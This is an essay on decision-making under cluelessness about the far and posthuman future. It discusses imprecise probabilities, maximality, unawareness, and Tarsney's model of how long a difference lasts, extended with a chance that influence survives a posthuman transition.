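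But saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer babies, and researchers have found evidence for both. A larger population may mean more inventions, or more damage to nature. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate of Bostrom's that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If that is even roughly right, the life the net saves is a tiny part of the comparison, and nobody knows whether the rest is positive or negative.

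### Precise and imprecise probabilities

Choosing whatever is best on average requires estimating the odds, and Mogensen doubts that our evidence supports exact estimates. An example he borrows from Daniel Ellsberg helps show why. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in some unknown mixture. The chance of drawing a red ball is 1/3, a precise probability. The chance of drawing a black one could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and if you keep that whole range instead of picking a number from it, you have an imprecise probability.

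Suppose you can bet on either red or black, and the prize is $100. On average, a bet on red is worth $33.33, and a bet on black is worth somewhere between $0 and $66.67. A person who insists on precise probabilities may say that black and yellow are equally likely, so black also has a chance of 1/3. She would then value the two bets equally, and raising the prize for black to $101 would make her prefer black. A person with imprecise probabilities would still have no clear preference, because a bet worth between $0 and $67.33 isn't clearly better than one worth $33.33.

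Mogensen defends a rule called maximality, under which you should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities you consider reasonable. Under this rule, you should take a certain $70 over a $100 bet on black, but you may bet on either red or black. Mogensen thinks at least one reasonable set of probabilities favours Make-A-Wish over the other charity, though he admits that he can't prove this and relies partly on intuition. If he is right, a donor who cares only about doing the most good may give to either charity.

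Maximality has the awkward consequence that you may pass up a certain gain. Suppose you think the chance of rain tomorrow could be anything from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and another does the reverse. Maximality allows you to turn down each bet, although taking both would earn you $5 whatever the weather. Under a stricter rule, you must choose the act whose worst expected value is highest, so you would always bet on red instead of black. Mogensen finds this rule too pessimistic for reason to require it.

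These examples also show that predicting the posthuman world is different from knowing how to improve it. A forecaster might earn a good Brier score on a thousand questions about that world, and so refute the strong claim, but still be clueless about whether a particular act today would make it better.

### Possibilities missing from the list

With the urn, you at least know that the ball will be red, black or yellow. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that in real decisions we can't conceive of many of the relevant futures, as if the urn might also contain things we have never thought of. An ordinary expected value is a sum over possible outcomes, so we can't calculate it properly if some of them are missing.

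DiGiovanni therefore proposes a version of expected value that explicitly allows for unawareness. He argues that the result is too imprecise to compare one strategy with another, and that our intuitions don't account for the factors we are unaware of precisely enough to help. He concludes that people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times should suspend judgment. A later summary, also titled *Cluelessness*, adds that this doesn't mean nothing we do matters. The argument is about impartial altruism, so you may still have other reasons to keep a promise or look after your children.

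A forecaster can still assign a probability to "something we haven't thought of", but that probability only measures how likely a surprise is. To choose between two acts, she needs to know which would turn out better if the surprise happened.

The argument has attracted a lot of criticism, including during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026. One entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that DiGiovanni's standard is what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that we may be able to work this out indirectly. In medicine, for example, a patient can't list everything a new drug might do to her, but she may know that most drugs with similar trial results have helped people. Judging posthuman minds this way is much harder, because there are no similar cases to look up.

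*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores whether we can learn something from a set of probabilities even when they don't all favour the same act. If 99 out of 100 reasonable estimates favour one policy, it seems odd to call the choice a toss-up. But somebody then has to decide how to count the estimates, which brings back some of the precision we were trying to avoid. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that the decision rule called maximality permits a very wide range of acts, and argues that the fault may lie with the ambition to weigh every consequence impartially.

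That last suggestion seems reasonable, because the further ahead an aim reaches, the more opportunity unknown effects have to outweigh the intended ones. A government that wants its citizens to be safe for the next twenty years isn't clueless in the way that a philanthropist who wants to improve the next million years may be.

### How long does a difference last?

To improve the far future on purpose, we need to be able to predict effects of our actions that matter. Some easy predictions don't help with this. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) is confident that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but he can't affect that. He can affect which way some photons will be travelling then, by pointing a laser at the sky tonight, but their direction doesn't matter.

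Tarsney sets aside the worry about imprecise probabilities and asks how long such an effect would last. His main example is a $1 million grant for pandemic prevention research, which might slightly raise the chance that a civilisation still exists in a thousand years. After that, two kinds of event could erase the grant's effect. Something else might destroy a civilisation that the grant had saved, or, if no civilisation had survived, a new intelligent species might evolve and build one.

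If such events come at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that the difference survives for t years is

e^(−rt)

The effect has about a 0.37 chance of lasting a thousand years if r = 0.001, but only about a 0.00005 chance if r = 0.01. A tenfold increase in the rate therefore makes it about eight thousand times less likely to last that long.

Tarsney's estimate of what the grant could achieve is deliberately pessimistic. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. The grant buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by

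p = 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

If civilisation stays on Earth and is worth 6 billion healthy years of life annually, as Tarsney assumes, the grant is worth about p × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r, or 0.00012/r healthy years. According to Thornley's *Summary*, a later version of the paper compares this with spending the $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 healthy years. The pandemic grant does better only if r is below about 0.000000012, or roughly one event in 80 million years, which is a very low rate to expect for a civilisation on one planet.

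The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the grant raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the later civilisation is worth a hundred times as much as ours, the grant does better if r is below about 0.006. If people settle other stars, the value of civilisation grows roughly as t³, so the total is proportional to 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r. Even Tarsney's pessimistic grant then does better if r is below about 0.000135.

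### Adding a posthuman transition

Tarsney's model has no special place for a posthuman mind, but we can add one. Let q be the chance that a difference we make now survives the arrival of such minds, whatever else happens. The chance that it still exists t years after their arrival is then

q × e^(−rt)

Here is that chance a thousand years after the transition:

| Chance of surviving the transition (q) | r = 0.0001 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
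|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 18% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 4% | 0.0005% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.00005% |

If r is 0.001, a transition with q = 0.1 does as much damage to our influence as 2,300 ordinary years.

Under the more generous assumptions about the pandemic grant, if civilisation stays on Earth and the transition happens within the next thousand years, the grant is worth about 60q/r healthy years. Public health is still worth 10,000. If r is 0.001, the grant does better only if q is more than about 1/6, and nobody knows whether it is. If someone thinks q could reasonably be anything from 0.01 to 0.9, some of her probabilities favour the grant and others favour public health, so maximality allows her to choose either.

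The value of q also depends on what the act is meant to change. A reform of the tax system probably has a low q, because minds that copy and merge themselves may have no use for income tax. Preventing human extinction before the transition has a much higher q, because humanity can't have posthuman descendants if it dies out first. The goal that engineers give the first superintelligence is a special case, because it would be part of the transition and so wouldn't have to survive it. If that goal led to lock-in, r might be very low afterwards.

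But a difference can last for a million years without being an improvement. Tarsney mentions the possibility that civilisations wander unpredictably between good and bad conditions. In that case, we could be sure of affecting whether a large civilisation exists but have no idea whether its existence would be good on balance. Multiplying by q can't solve this, because q measures how long the effect lasts, not whether we should want it.

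### Four ways to choose

Someone who maximises expected value has to choose a number for q, even if it is little more than a guess. The value of the grant is proportional to q, so only the average value of q matters. If she thinks q has a one-in-five chance of being 0.9 and is otherwise 0, she should use 0.18, which is just enough to favour the pandemic grant in the example. So a person can think the strong claim is probably true and still have a reason to act on the chance that it's false.

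This is a useful reply to Bostrom's worry, but it has strange implications. Thornley gives an example in which the grant is over a hundred billion times better than spending on public health. That figure depends on small chances of settling the stars, of a very stable civilisation, and of an average star supporting at least 10²⁵ lives. Multiplying those chances by Tarsney's pessimistic figure for the grant gives a probability of about 2 in 10²⁶ that everything works out. Many people would refuse that bet, and Tarsney himself is uneasy about it. Refusing because the probability is so tiny is not the same mistake as ignoring a 5% risk of disaster.

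People who distrust any single estimate could look for robust choices, which do reasonably well across many possibilities. For example, protecting power stations from sabotage would help against a criminal gang or a hostile superintelligence, so it would be useful even if no posthuman mind ever appeared. DiGiovanni's argument is a problem here too, since a choice that does well in every future we have listed may do badly in one we haven't. Still, protecting power stations would bring enough benefit within a few decades to justify the expense, and that benefit doesn't depend on what happens in a million years.

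Keeping options open makes sense if we expect to learn something. In the earlier example, creating posthumans had an expected value of 0, but knowing beforehand whether it would go well would be worth 50. Suppose a five-year pause loses us 10 in value and gives us a 30% chance of finding out. The pause is worth 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5, so we should take it. If the chance is only 10%, the pause is worth −5, and we shouldn't. Roden would probably put the chance very low, but people who think weaker systems can teach us something about stronger ones should put it higher.

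We also have to know which acts would close off our options. A rule such as "don't build anything you can't switch off" helps only if we can tell beforehand which things we couldn't switch off.

Delay can be worthwhile even if we learn nothing from it. If the transition comes ten years later, people get ten more years of a world they roughly understand. They also lose ten years of whatever good the new minds might have done, and they stay exposed to other dangers. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over ten years is about 1%. Someone who thinks the extra time would make the transition 5 percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe should be willing to accept that risk. Someone who accepts the strong claim can't give any such figure, and can only say that the present world still works.
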